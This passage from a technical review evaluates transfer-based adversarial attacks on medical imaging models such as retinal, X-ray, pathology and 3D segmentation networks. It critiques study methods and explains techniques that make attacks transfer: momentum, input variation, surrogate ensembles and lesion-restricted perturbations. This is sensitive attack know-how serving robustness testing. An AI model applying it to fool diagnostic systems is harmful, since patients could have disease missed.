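The clean column is needed to interpret the others, because models with similar AUCs after an attack may have started from different ones. At a budget of 0.02, FGSM lowers AUC to 0.55 on X-rays, a drop of 0.20, and to 0.56 on lymph node patches, a drop of 0.31.

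Larger budgets generally do more damage, so the limit depends on how much change someone would notice. The first team judged the images by eye and also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how well two images agree in local brightness, contrast and pattern, with 1 for identical images. They chose 0.02 because it was the largest budget at which the changes still looked subtle in every task, and because in most tasks attacks transferred substantially better at 0.02 than at 0.01.

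Bortsova and colleagues found perturbations of size 0.02 easiest to see on the X-rays, but their supplement reports a lower SSIM, which indicates a larger change, for FGSM on retinal photographs (0.92) than on X-rays (0.95). There is no accepted SSIM threshold below which a change becomes visible, and the researchers would prefer a blinded study with medical experts.

Much of the research on everyday photographs allows far larger changes, often 16 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that changes this large can disrupt the content of an image, which lowers the accuracy of many models even if they share no weakness. Its main protocol allows 4 steps, or about 0.03 on the scale above. It also uses targeted attacks at 16 steps, because general damage rarely produces one particular wrong class. Targeting doesn't help in a yes/no task,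 where there is only one wrong class.

The altered image also has to work after the attacker saves it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed and benchmarked transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and found that several studies tested images with fractional pixel values that ordinary image files cannot store. They recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before showing it to the target. A change of 0.02 is about two and a half steps of an 8-bit image, so rounding up would exceed the budget and rounding down would weaken the attack. Rounding matters much less for X-rays stored with 12 bits per pixel, so the tester should use the format the target receives in practice.

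### The white-box baseline

If a transfer attack fools the target on only 5% of images, the two models may have little in common, or the attack code may be faulty. Running the attack on the surrogate usually shows which. If it fails there too, the problem is probably the code or its settings.

A white-box attack on the target measures how vulnerable the target is at that budget. "Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses" uses this figure to define a normalised transfer rate:

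$$\text{normalised transfer rate} = \frac{\text{success of the transfer attack on the target}}{\text{success of the white-box attack on the target}}$$

For example, if a transfer attack succeeds 20% of the time and a white-box attack on the same target succeeds 25% of the time, the normalised rate is 0.8 and the attacker loses little by not having the weights. If the white-box attack succeeds 100% of the time, the normalised rate is 0.2. The results of Bortsova and colleagues lack this baseline, so we cannot tell from them how far below 0.44 a white-box attack would have pushed the retinal AUC. A manufacturer testing its own model can measure the baseline because it has the weights.

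Carlini and colleagues list several checks on the baseline. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, doubling the number of steps should not increase success, and transfer should succeed less often than a white-box attack. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows that relying on FGSM alone can mislead a tester. With a budget of 16 steps, FGSM fooled a ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and the same altered images fooled VGG-16 on 54.6%. From these figures alone, the attack would seem to transfer completely. An iterative version of FGSM raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6%, but only 36.5% of its images fooled VGG-16.

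Iterative attacks such as PGD should outperform the single-step FGSM in the white-box run. In the transfer run, FGSM can do better even when the test has no errors. On the retinal photographs, for example, FGSM reduced the AUC to 0.44, while PGD reduced it only to 0.56.

### Control noise

Adversarial perturbations also degrade the image slightly, and some models perform poorly on any degraded image. To measure this effect, Bortsova and colleagues moved each perturbation's values to random positions in the image. The shuffled perturbation contains the same values, but they no longer line up with the gradient. Gaussian noise is a more common control, but its size does not automatically match the perturbation's.

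In ophthalmology, the FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.02 reduced the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the same perturbation with its pixels shuffled left it at 0.85. Nearly all the damage therefore came from the pattern of the changes. At larger budgets, the shuffled noise also did damage. With a budget of 0.06, perturbations made with one DenseNet-121 reduced the AUC of a separately trained DenseNet-121 from 0.84 to 0.32, and shuffled noise reduced it to 0.66. By that measure, about a third of the loss (0.18 out of 0.52) was ordinary image corruption. A tester who chose 0.06 for its larger drop in AUC would have considerably overstated the adversarial effect.

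Shuffling is an imperfect control because it turns any smooth patches or coarse textures in the perturbation into fine grain, which a model might tolerate even if it can't tolerate the original patterns. A tester could add a second control that keeps the texture by giving each image the perturbation computed for a different image. However, some perturbations fool a model on many images, so this control may itself have an adversarial effect. It is best to report results for both controls.

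For special cases, Carlini and colleagues propose a harsher check that tries at least 10,000 samples of random noise on each image and confirms that they succeed less often than a white-box attack. This tests whether any random change within the budget can fool the model. Shuffled noise measures the average damage from such a change, which is the figure to compare with a transfer attack.

### Results for each pair

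The averages in the budget table hide large differences between pairs. These are the AUCs for FGSM at 0.02 from the supplement:

| Surrogate | Target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

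The retinal average of 0.44 combines one pair at 0.29 with three pairs between 0.45 and 0.52. The pathology average of 0.56 falls between two pairs below 0.5 and two well above 0.6. Someone deciding whether a product is safe needs to know the worst pair that a real attacker could assemble, which the average does not show.

Small differences between pairs may be due to chance. Each figure seems to come from a single trained surrogate and a single trained target, and training from a different random start could change it by a few hundredths. Training each model several times would show how much the figures vary.

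### AUC, Dice score and attack success rate

AUC does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold for referral. That makes models easier to compare, but it can hide the harm an attack does to patients. Take four invented patients and a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Diseased A | Diseased B | Healthy C | Healthy D | AUC | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0% |
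| Moves every score 0.15 the wrong way | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| Moves every score 0.25 the wrong way | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Moves every score 0.45 the wrong way | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 | 100% |
| Halves every score | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the model misses both diseased patients, but the AUC is still perfect because both score higher than the healthy patients. AUC also reflects an attack on every image in the test set, whereas a fraudulent clinic might alter only a few. Attack success rate is easier to apply to a clinic if the tester fixes the threshold before the attack and counts missed disease separately from false alarms.

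Attack success is harder to define when an image has several labels. If a chest X-ray model gets each of 14 labels right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 14 right on only 49% of clean images. Requiring every label to be correct would therefore give a 51% error rate before any attack. Testers can avoid this by counting success separately for each label, or by using the mean AUC, as Bortsova and colleagues did.

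Models that outline an organ or a tumour (segmentation) need another measure. The usual one is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region $P$ with the true region $T$:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900, of which 855 are correct. The Dice score is 90. If the model still marks 900 pixels after an attack but only 285 are correct, the score falls by 60 points to 30. The fall in the average score can be misleading, because a drop from 90 to 80 could mean that every outline is slightly worse or that the model now misses one tumour in nine completely. A tester should report how the losses are distributed, or count the images whose score falls below a clinically useful level.

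### Removing errors that were already there

Carlini and colleagues note that not every paper restricts success to images that the target model classified correctly when clean. Suppose a target misclassifies 200 of 1,000 images when they are clean and 500 after the attack, with 180 images in both groups. The naive success rate is 500/1,000, or 50%. But the attack could only succeed on the 800 images that the target had classified correctly, and it turned 500 − 180 = 320 of those into errors. The corrected success rate is 320/800, or 40%.

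The 180 images in both groups have to be counted individually. Subtracting the two totals gives 300 new errors and a rate of 37.5%, which is too low because the attack also corrected 20 of the original mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow counted images on which the target changed its answer, which would include those 20 and give 340 for a yes/no model.

Errors caused by control noise should also be subtracted. If the attack makes the target model misread 40% of the 800 images and shuffled perturbations make it misread 24, or 3%, the attack itself accounts for 40% − 3% = 37 percentage points. With 800 images, the 40% has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, and more if several images come from the same patient.

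When comparing several models, "Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses" keeps only the images that every model classifies correctly when clean. This tests all the models on the same images, but it removes the hardest ones, which are often the borderline cases that an attack can change most easily. If five models were each 80% accurate and their errors were independent, only about 33% of the images would remain, though the share would be higher for real models because they tend to make many of the same mistakes.

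A transfer test can overstate transfer if it doesn't correct for images the target model already misclassifies. Wang and colleagues divide the number of misclassified adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples, without correcting for the target's errors on clean images. Adding momentum to iterative FGSM, a change meant to improve transfer, raised success on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. Against an adversarially trained target, it raised success only from 39.7% to 40.6%, and most of the targeted attacks succeeded on 0.3% of images or fewer. This is probably because the target already misclassifies almost 40% of the clean images and the attacks add very few errors.

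### A test in which the budget hardly matters

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger medical test in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, and this problem may affect nearly every result. They used four CNNs, three ViTs, seven attacks, and four datasets covering tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. They tested every surrogate on every target in the same architecture family at five budgets, for a total of 3,500 configurations. When the budget grew 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate for transfer between CNNs rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

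A tester should worry if attack success stays flat as the perturbation budget grows. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that success increases with the budget, and the AUCs of Bortsova and colleagues fall steeply over a narrow range of budgets. However, a flat curve does not prove that a test is faulty. In the pathology experiment of Bortsova and colleagues, PGD examples made on DenseNet-121 reduced Inception-v3's AUC from 0.86 on clean images to 0.78 at the smallest budget and 0.75 at every larger one. The drop from the clean AUC and the comparison with shuffled noise show that the attack had an effect, and AUC did change with the budget for the other model pairs.

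Curl and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor a noise control. They used networks pre-trained on ImageNet "without fine-tuning", so the networks had never trained on the medical task. A network with an untrained output layer can do little better than guess. Their three single-label datasets have five, seven and nine classes, and if the classes are equally common, guessing is wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time. They define success as the percentage of perturbed inputs that the target misclassifies, so much of it may be error that was present before the attack.

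To see how much this could matter, suppose the CNNs misread 75% of the clean images on average. It could hardly have been more, because they misread 75.5% under the weakest transfer attacks. If the attacks corrected none of these errors, the corrected success rate is

$$\frac{\text{reported rate} - 0.75}{1 - 0.75}$$

Assuming a clean error rate of 75%, the corrected transfer rate would rise from 2% to 16% as the budget grows, so the curve would no longer be flat. The reported white-box rates of 93.1% to 94.1% would become 72% to 76%. Transfer success as a share of white-box success would fall from more than four-fifths to about 3% at the smallest budget and about a fifth at the largest. A lower clean error rate would shrink the correction.

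Other results also suggest that the figures mostly reflect the target models. Transfer success was between 81.2% and 82.4% on Inception-v3 and between 72.0% and 73.5% on ResNet50, whichever CNN was the surrogate. If transfer depends on what two models share, changing the surrogate should make more difference than that. The choice of attack also made little difference, with all the methods except an ensemble attack averaging transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the same kinds of attack gave very different results on ordinary targets.

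The ensemble attack appears to have used the target's own gradients, in which case it is not a transfer attack. Curl and colleagues describe it as using gradients from all the surrogates in a family, and every model in the family is also a target. Its rate of 92.3%, almost the same as its white-box rate of 93.4%, therefore may not support their conclusion that combining gradients is an effective way to make attacks transfer. A valid version would exclude the target from the surrogates each time.

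On the chest X-rays, ViTs had an attack success rate of 100% in both the white-box and the transfer setting, while transfer between CNNs reached only 52.8%. Curl and colleagues attribute the gap to the dataset's multiple labels. They may be right, but the rate would also be exactly 100% if the ViTs got at least one of the 14 labels wrong on every clean image and the test counted any wrong label as a success. The size of the perturbation budgets is also uncertain, because the paper gives them as fractions of 255 but the inputs were rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The smallest budget was 0.8% of the intensity range if the attack came before this rescaling, or 0.4% if it came after.

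Curl and colleagues interpret the flat curve differently. They found almost no correlation between success rate and three measures of how much an image had changed: SSIM, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio. They conclude that success is "decoupled" from the size and visibility of the perturbation across architectures and image types, and that an evaluation should report several measures together.

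Their advice is sound whatever caused the flat curve, because two attacks with equal success rates can differ greatly in how visible they are. The decoupling is much less certain, since the same weak correlations would appear if the models already misclassified a large and constant share of the unaltered images. The strong correlations among the three image measures also follow partly from how the measures are defined. For images of a fixed size, the signal-to-noise ratio is a function of the Euclidean length, so the two were guaranteed to have a perfect inverse rank correlation. Curl and colleagues have put their code and data online, and running the seven models on the unaltered test images would show how much of the reported success came from errors that existed before the attack.

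## How transfer compares with white-box success

An attacker with full access to a medical imaging model can usually make it fail almost completely. If the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model instead, the share of that damage it still causes depends heavily on the attack method. In one 2024 study of networks that outline organs and tumours, that share ranged from 3% to 88%, and the 3% came from one of the strongest white-box attacks.

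### The first medical comparisons

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers built like the best systems of the time, one each to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, melanoma in skin photographs, and diabetic retinopathy that needs referral. Each was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on public images. The researchers ran white-box and black-box PGD attacks and reported that both were highly successful on all three tasks.

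Later that year, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured white-box and transfer attacks on the same 200 X-rays. They trained two large CNNs, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, from random weights to separate "disease" from "no finding". They attacked each network directly, then tested it on adversarial images made with the other. They also built a version of each network that replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small region, with average pooling, which takes the region's mean. The last column below shows the accuracy lost to transferred PGD divided by the accuracy lost to white-box PGD.

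| Target | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2, max pooling | 70% | 0% | 43% | 39% |
| NASNet-Large, max pooling | 73% | 0% | 51% | 30% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, average pooling | 71% | 0% | 52% | 27% |
| NASNet-Large, average pooling | 72% | 0% | 58% | 19% |

These shares could be too low, because the attacks searched for the smallest change that fooled the surrogate, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. After a successful attack on a diseased image, the probabilities were only about 0.50 to 0.55. The search for minimal changes is probably also why all five gradient-based attacks gave transfer results within three percentage points of one another for each target.

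These figures could also be too high because the networks were weak. Answering "no finding" every time would have scored 53.5% on these images, so a network with 70% accuracy probably had low confidence in many of its predictions, which would make them easy to change. The figures are also noisy. Contrast reductions found on NASNet-Large raised the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 70% to 81%, when a useful attack should lower it. The average-pooling versions lost less accuracy under transfer, but the surrogate and target seem to have changed together, so it's unclear which change mattered.

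Bortsova and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Paschali and colleagues, which covered chest X-rays and brain MRI and found attacks effective in both settings. They criticize all three studies for not tuning the perturbation budget and for training the surrogate and the target on the same images. The studies by Paschali and by Asgari Taghanaki and their colleagues also left out some attack settings. The three studies are good evidence that transfer happens in medical imaging, which later work has confirmed many times, but poor evidence of how much transfer to expect.

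### Small budgets are enough only with the target's weights

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) varied how much white-box attacks could change an image. Medical models failed almost completely under far smaller changes than models trained on everyday photographs did, and the researchers concluded that medical models are easier to attack.

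On the first-order account, a model that fails at a tiny budget has a steep loss gradient. But a transfer attacker gains only the fraction $r$ of what that gradient offers. If a white-box attack needs a budget $\epsilon_W$ to raise the loss by some amount, a transferred FGSM attack needs

$$\epsilon_T \approx \frac{\epsilon_W}{r}$$

to raise it by the same amount. Suppose one step of an 8-bit image, about 0.4% of the intensity range, is enough in the white-box case. With $r$ at 10%, the transfer attacker needs ten steps, or about 4% of the range. To stay within the 1% that Bortsova and colleagues judged subtle, the attacker would need a surrogate with $r$ of about 40%. (The starting figure is invented, and the approximation gets worse as the budget grows.)

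Bortsova and colleagues made this point in reply to Ma and colleagues, and their measurements are consistent with it. In their transfer experiments, perturbations became visible before they did most of their damage. In all three tasks, PGD reduced the AUC most at a budget of 0.06, three times the largest budget that still looked subtle. They concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to the weights. They also doubted that budgets alone show which applications are harder to attack, since people may also notice a given budget sooner on the images where it does more damage.

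Both findings can be true, because they describe different attackers. The reply is limited, though, because the networks in that budget experiment all started from random weights, and the same group found much stronger transfer at a budget of 0.02 between some pre-trained networks.

### Six segmentation networks and four sets of scans

The most detailed comparison so far concerns segmentation. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, trained six networks to outline structures in three-dimensional scans. Two were CNNs (UNet and SegResNet), two used transformers (UNETR and SwinUNETR), and two (UMamba-B and UMamba-E) combined a CNN with a state-space model, a newer design that handles long-range relationships at a lower computing cost than a transformer. All six started from random weights, and the researchers trained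 a separate copy of each on every dataset:

- BTCV has 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 organs marked.
- AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 abdominal CT scans from 12 medical centres.
- ACDC has 150 MRI scans of diseased hearts.
- Hecktor has 524 combined CT and PET scans of patients with head and neck cancer, with the tumours marked.

They ran FGSM, PGD and CosPGD, a variant of PGD designed for segmentation. All three could change each voxel (a 3D pixel) by up to 8/255 on an intensity scale from 0 to 1. PGD and CosPGD, which are iterative, took 20 steps.

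A fourth attack, the volumetric adversarial frequency attack (VAFA), divides the scan into cubes 32 voxels wide and describes each cube as a sum of waves, from broad and smooth to very fine. It then discards some of this information to make the network fail. Its limit, $q_{max}$, applies to the waves, not the voxels, so it has no fixed equivalent in steps of 255.

On the BTCV scans with UNet as the surrogate, PGD lowers UNet's Dice score by 43.7 points, but the same altered scans lower the other five networks' scores by only 1.3 points on average, or 3% as much. Gaussian noise lowers those five scores by 0.7 points. FGSM is weaker on UNet, at 26.2 points, but lowers the others' scores by 3.4 points (13%). VAFA lowers UNet's score by 56.2 points and the others' by 43.4 (77%).

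These percentages are relative to the damage to the surrogate. The normalised transfer rate is instead relative to the damage from a white-box attack on the target, but it ranks the attacks in the same order: about 3% for PGD, 16% for FGSM and 77% for VAFA. The table shows which other datasets follow the same pattern. Each cell gives UNet's own loss, the mean loss of the other five networks, and the second as a percentage of the first.

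| Scans | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 26.2 → 3.4 (13%) | 43.7 → 1.3 (3%) | 56.2 → 43.4 (77%) |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 29.9 → 6.4 (21%) | 47.7 → 2.9 (6%) | 55.9 → 49.1 (88%) |
| ACDC | 30.0 → 3.7 (12%) | 64.1 → 2.0 (3%) | 35.7 → 23.3 (65%) |
| Hecktor | 30.1 → 12.7 (42%) | 39.8 → 5.7 (14%) | 29.6 → 8.4 (28%) |

On the heart scans, PGD does nearly twice as much damage as VAFA in the white-box test but less than a tenth as much after transfer. A tester who chose between them by white-box results would therefore pick the attack that transfers less well.

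On the Hecktor scans, pixel attacks transfer better than on the other datasets and VAFA transfers worse. FGSM was the best of the four attacks with most surrogates, though not against every target. On images made with UMamba-B, SegResNet lost 25.1 points to PGD and 19.2 to FGSM. Malik and colleagues don't explain why Hecktor differs. One possible reason is that they trained the Hecktor networks for 500 passes through the data instead of 5,000, which may have left the networks smoother. Attacks made on smoother surrogates tend to transfer better. The task is also different, since tumours vary in location and shape far more than organs do.

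Of the surrogates, SwinUNETR produced the most transferable adversarial scans on three of the four datasets. Malik and colleagues attribute this to its mix of transformer and CNN parts. UNETR was usually the hardest model to attack, in both the transfer and white-box settings. Pixel attacks also failed to transfer to SAM-Med3D, a large model trained on many segmentation datasets, and VAFA was less effective against it than against the networks trained on a single dataset.

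### How far to trust the 77%

The very low figures for PGD are, if anything, slightly too high. Malik and colleagues averaged the absolute change in each scan's Dice score, so a scan that improved by one point counts the same as one that lost a point. For example, Gaussian noise on the BTCV scans lowered UMamba-E's average Dice score by only 0.38 points, from 77.06 to 76.68, but the reported damage is 1.72. Some of the 1.3 points reported for transferred PGD therefore probably comes from gains and losses that would cancel out in an ordinary average.

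The high figures for VAFA are harder to interpret because, unlike the pixel attacks, VAFA doesn't have to keep the change to each voxel within 8/255. Malik and colleagues compared how visible the changes were using LPIPS, a similarity score computed with a neural network, but no radiologist judged the images. By LPIPS, VAFA's scans were generally closer to the originals than those of the pixel attacks, except on ACDC, where PGD scored better.

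VAFA's transfer can also depend on its limit, $q_{max}$. When Malik and colleagues lowered $q_{max}$ from 30 to 20 on BTCV, the other networks' average loss on adversarial scans made with UNet fell from 43.4 points to about 11. Transferred PGD still had almost no effect at half its earlier budget, with an average loss of 0.5 points. On AbdomenCT-1k, VAFA's average loss was about 49 points at both limits, which is hard to reconcile with the drop on BTCV.

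VAFA also lacks a proper noise control. It works by discarding information, and a network might do badly on any scan that has lost the same amount, even if no attacker chose what to remove. Gaussian noise does not test this, because it adds fine grain and leaves the broad patterns intact. The ACDC results give some reason to suspect this problem, because UMamba-B lost between 27.0 and 30.5 Dice points whichever of the other five networks served as the surrogate, compared with 34.8 in the white-box attack. The results of Curl and colleagues raised the same doubt, because they also barely depended on the surrogate. A fair control would discard randomly selected wave information up to the same limit.

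### Why more steps can help less

The same reversal appeared in the retinal experiment of Bortsova and colleagues, where FGSM transferred better than PGD. An explanation comes from the team that won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition on everyday photographs, organised by Kurakin and colleagues. The team described a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting the surrogate. FGSM calculates the gradient once and uses it for the whole budget. The gradient is inaccurate for larger changes, so FGSM underfits the surrogate and wastes part of its budget. An iterative attack recalculates the gradient at each step and can end at a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate. It has then overfitted, much as a model does when it memorises its training images.

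The pixel in the earlier worked example shows how this happens. FGSM darkened it by 0.02, but PGD ended up brightening it by 0.01. Suppose the target's slope at this pixel stays at −0.5. The FGSM change then raises the target's loss by (−0.02) × (−0.5) = 0.01, while the PGD change lowers it by 0.005, since 0.01 × (−0.5) = −0.005. The surrogate's first gradient at this pixel had the same sign as the target's, but its later gradients reflected the curvature of the surrogate's own loss.

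A tester can't detect this kind of overfitting from the surrogate alone, because the attack keeps improving there. To look for it, the tester can save the altered images after each step and run them all on a second model. If success on the second model peaks and then falls while success on the surrogate keeps rising, the attack has too many steps.

### Four ways to make an attack transfer

The methods that researchers use to raise transfer all try to keep what many models share and lose what is specific to one surrogate.

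**Momentum.** The winning team kept a running total of past gradients and used its sign for each step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over (the team used 1, which keeps all of it). Dividing by $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives each step equal weight. In the worked example, the gradients were −0.8, −0.3, −0.1, +0.2, +0.4 and +0.3. If we leave out the division and keep those gradients fixed for simplicity, the running totals are −0.8, −1.1, −1.2, −1.0, −0.6 and −0.3. The total never turns positive, so the pixel stays dark, as it did under FGSM. Momentum lets the attack take many steps without reversing direction each time the surrogate's gradient changes sign.

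With input variation, the attacker randomly shifts, resizes or otherwise disturbs the image before each gradient calculation. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions in one network stops working when the image moves slightly, so the attack has to find one that works across all the variations. In the deepfake experiments of Mamede and colleagues, the attack built to survive such changes fooled other detectors more often than AutoAttack did, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

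**Several surrogates.** An image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. A simple model shows why. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a common part, with squared length 1, and a private part, with squared length 9, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. Averaging the gradients of $K$ surrogates keeps the common part and reduces the squared length of the private part to $9/K$. The alignment with the target's gradient is then

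$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 9/K)(1 + 9)}}$$

This gives 0.10 for one surrogate and 0.18 for four. It cannot exceed 0.32 with any number of surrogates, because part of the target is not shared with any of them. Real surrogates also have some of their quirks in common, so each extra one helps less than calculated here. The surrogate set must exclude the target, but the ensemble attack of Curl and colleagues appears to have included it.

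In the competition, the winning team combined momentum with eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained. It averaged their logits and attacked the combined model as a single network. The limit on how far each pixel could change varied from 4 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The attack caused an error 78% of the time across all defences and images, compared with 35% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. Its success rate was only about 14% against the most resistant defence.

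Some of that 78% is probably not transfer. In the targeted track, the same team saw no transfer, so it attacked several widely used networks instead. Its images still produced the chosen wrong class 40% of the time, so many of the defences must have closely resembled those networks. This is a warning for medical imaging, where many products start from the same few public networks.

Malik and colleagues filtered VAFA's perturbations by frequency and found that the broad, slowly varying part did nearly all the damage. They believe such changes affect general patterns that different networks all use, whereas fine-grained changes depend more on the details of one network. This fits the poor transfer of pixel attacks, whose fine-grained part did noticeable white-box damage on the AbdomenCT-1k and ACDC scans. But the filtering test measured damage only in the white-box setting. Testing the explanation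 would require transferring the smooth and fine parts separately and comparing the results.

### An attack confined to the lesion

Another idea is to use medical knowledge to guess what the models share. Classifiers of skin or retinal disease presumably all have to rely on the diseased area but may use the background differently. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore restricted the perturbation to the diseased area. They also wanted to make the perturbation harder to detect, citing Ma and colleagues' finding that medical adversarial examples are easy to detect because so much of the change falls outside the lesion.

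LatAtk first uses a segmentation network to mark the lesion. A second network, the generator, then produces a perturbation, and the attack keeps only the part inside the marked area. Training the generator balances three aims: making the surrogate give a wrong answer, changing the surrogate's class activation map (which shows how strongly each part of the image supports the correct answer), and preserving fine texture so that the change is hard to see. The attack measures texture by comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours.

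Li and colleagues tested transfer on two public datasets, one with seven kinds of skin lesion and one with five grades of diabetic retinopathy. The models were four CNNs pre-trained on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet and Inception-v3. The rates below are averages over the 12 pairs in which surrogate and target differ.

| Attack | Skin lesions | Retinopathy grades |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19% | 78% |
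| PGD | 23% | 80% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 35% | 73% |
| The same with variance tuning | 41% | 46% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 25% | 74% |
| SMIA | 20% | 84% |
| LatAtk | 57% | 90% |

Variance tuning adjusts each gradient using the gradients around the previous image. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and SMIA (stabilized medical image attacks) is an earlier method designed for medical images. LatAtk has the highest average on both datasets, but its lead depends on the task. When Li and colleagues reduced the skin task to two classes, benign and malignant, LatAtk beat the next-best method by only 1.45 percentage points on average.

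Several problems make these rates hard to use as a guide to real exposure:

- The tables contain no white-box results, so there is no way to say what share of white-box success transferred.
- Li and colleagues state the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. They justify 0.1 by saying that medical images are easier to attack, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it would exceed the 16/255 common in work on everyday photographs. The smaller figure fits their argument better.
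- Their success rate requires that the surrogate classified the clean image correctly, but not that the target did. The retinal models were only 82% to 87% accurate on clean images, so some of the successes are old errors.
- They trained the lesion-marking network on skin images alone, and they don't explain how it finds lesions in a retina.
- On the skin images, the variance-tuning attack scored exactly 57.81% against ResNet50 with each of the three surrogates, 41.34% against DenseNet and 33.95% against Inception-v3. Three different surrogates should not give identical results to two decimal places, so that row is probably wrong.

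The main evidence for the lesion idea comes from Li and colleagues, who removed one component of their method at a time. Without the segmentation step, the altered images looked less like the originals and fooled the models less often. The drop in fooling rate supports the claim that models share more inside the lesion than outside it. Restricting the perturbation to the lesion cannot improve the best achievable white-box result, because an unrestricted attack could make the same change. But the restriction can improve transfer if it stops the perturbation from exploiting quirks in how the surrogate treats the background. A direct check would be to restrict the perturbation to a random area of the same size and see whether the advantage disappears.

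### Choosing attacks for a test

A manufacturer that tested the BTCV networks only with PGD would have reported an average loss of 1.3 Dice points and might have concluded that a private model was safe. A different attack using the same surrogate and scans caused a loss of 43 points. On the retinal images of Li and colleagues, with DenseNet as the surrogate and VGG16 as the target, success rates ranged from 36% to 95% depending only on the attack.

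No method was strongest on every dataset. Momentum beat plain PGD on the skin images but lost to it on the retinal ones, and VAFA was far ahead on three sets of scans but behind on Hecktor. A tester should therefore run several attacks that fail for different reasons. A reasonable minimum is FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, the same attack on several surrogates with varied inputs, and an attack that makes broad, smooth changes. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes research on attacking chest X-ray models as still limited and mostly focused on attacks that alter the image directly, so published results for that task may not reflect weaknesses that other kinds of attack would expose.

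For each target, the main figure should be the strongest attack's result, shown beside the white-box result, because adding a weak attack lowers the average over attacks. The attacks also need a common limit on visible change, since a voxel budget and a frequency limit cannot be compared directly.

Picking the best of many attacks favours those that did well by chance. The retinal test set of Li and colleagues had 366 images, so a success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one attack is better than another. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attack on one set of images and measuring its success rate on another. Counting a success whenever any of the attacks on an image fools the model gives an upper bound on the success rate of any single attack, as it did for Mamede and colleagues.

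## Choosing the surrogate's training data

A transfer attack can look serious or nearly harmless depending on which images are used to train the surrogate. In one retinal experiment, changing only those images raised the target's AUC after the attack from 0.44 to 0.75. A tester should therefore choose training images that match what a particular attacker could get.

| Surrogate's training images | Attacker it stands for |
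|---|---|
| The target's own | Anyone, if the manufacturer trained on public data. Otherwise an insider, or someone with a leaked copy |
| Other patients from the same source | Someone at the hospital that supplied the manufacturer's images |
| Fewer images from the same source | A clinic or individual with access to a small part of that hospital's archive |
| Images from another hospital or scanner | An outsider attacking a model trained on private images |

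The first row is data parity, and the others are forms of data disparity. Some attackers fall in between. For example, if a manufacturer trains the target on a public dataset plus its own private scans, an outsider can get only the public images.

Szegedy and colleagues ran the first test of whether adversarial examples transfer between models trained on different data in 2013. They split the MNIST handwritten digits into two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 images and trained small fully connected networks on each. Adversarial examples transferred much less well when the surrogate and target had trained on different sets, and even less well when their architectures also differed. When Bortsova and colleagues took up the question in 2020, they knew of no later study that had focused on it, for medical images or any others.

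### The same images, other patients, or fewer of them

For each architecture, Bortsova and colleagues trained a target on d1 and three surrogates: one on d1, one on d2 (the other half of the data, from different patients) and one on about half of d2. The smallest sets held 19,514 retinal photographs, 23,666 chest X-rays and 73,728 lymph node patches. Every network in this experiment started from random weights, and the budget was again 0.02.

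The table gives the target's AUC, averaged across FGSM and PGD attacks and both target architectures. The percentages express the damage as a share of the damage caused using a surrogate of the same type trained on the target's own images.

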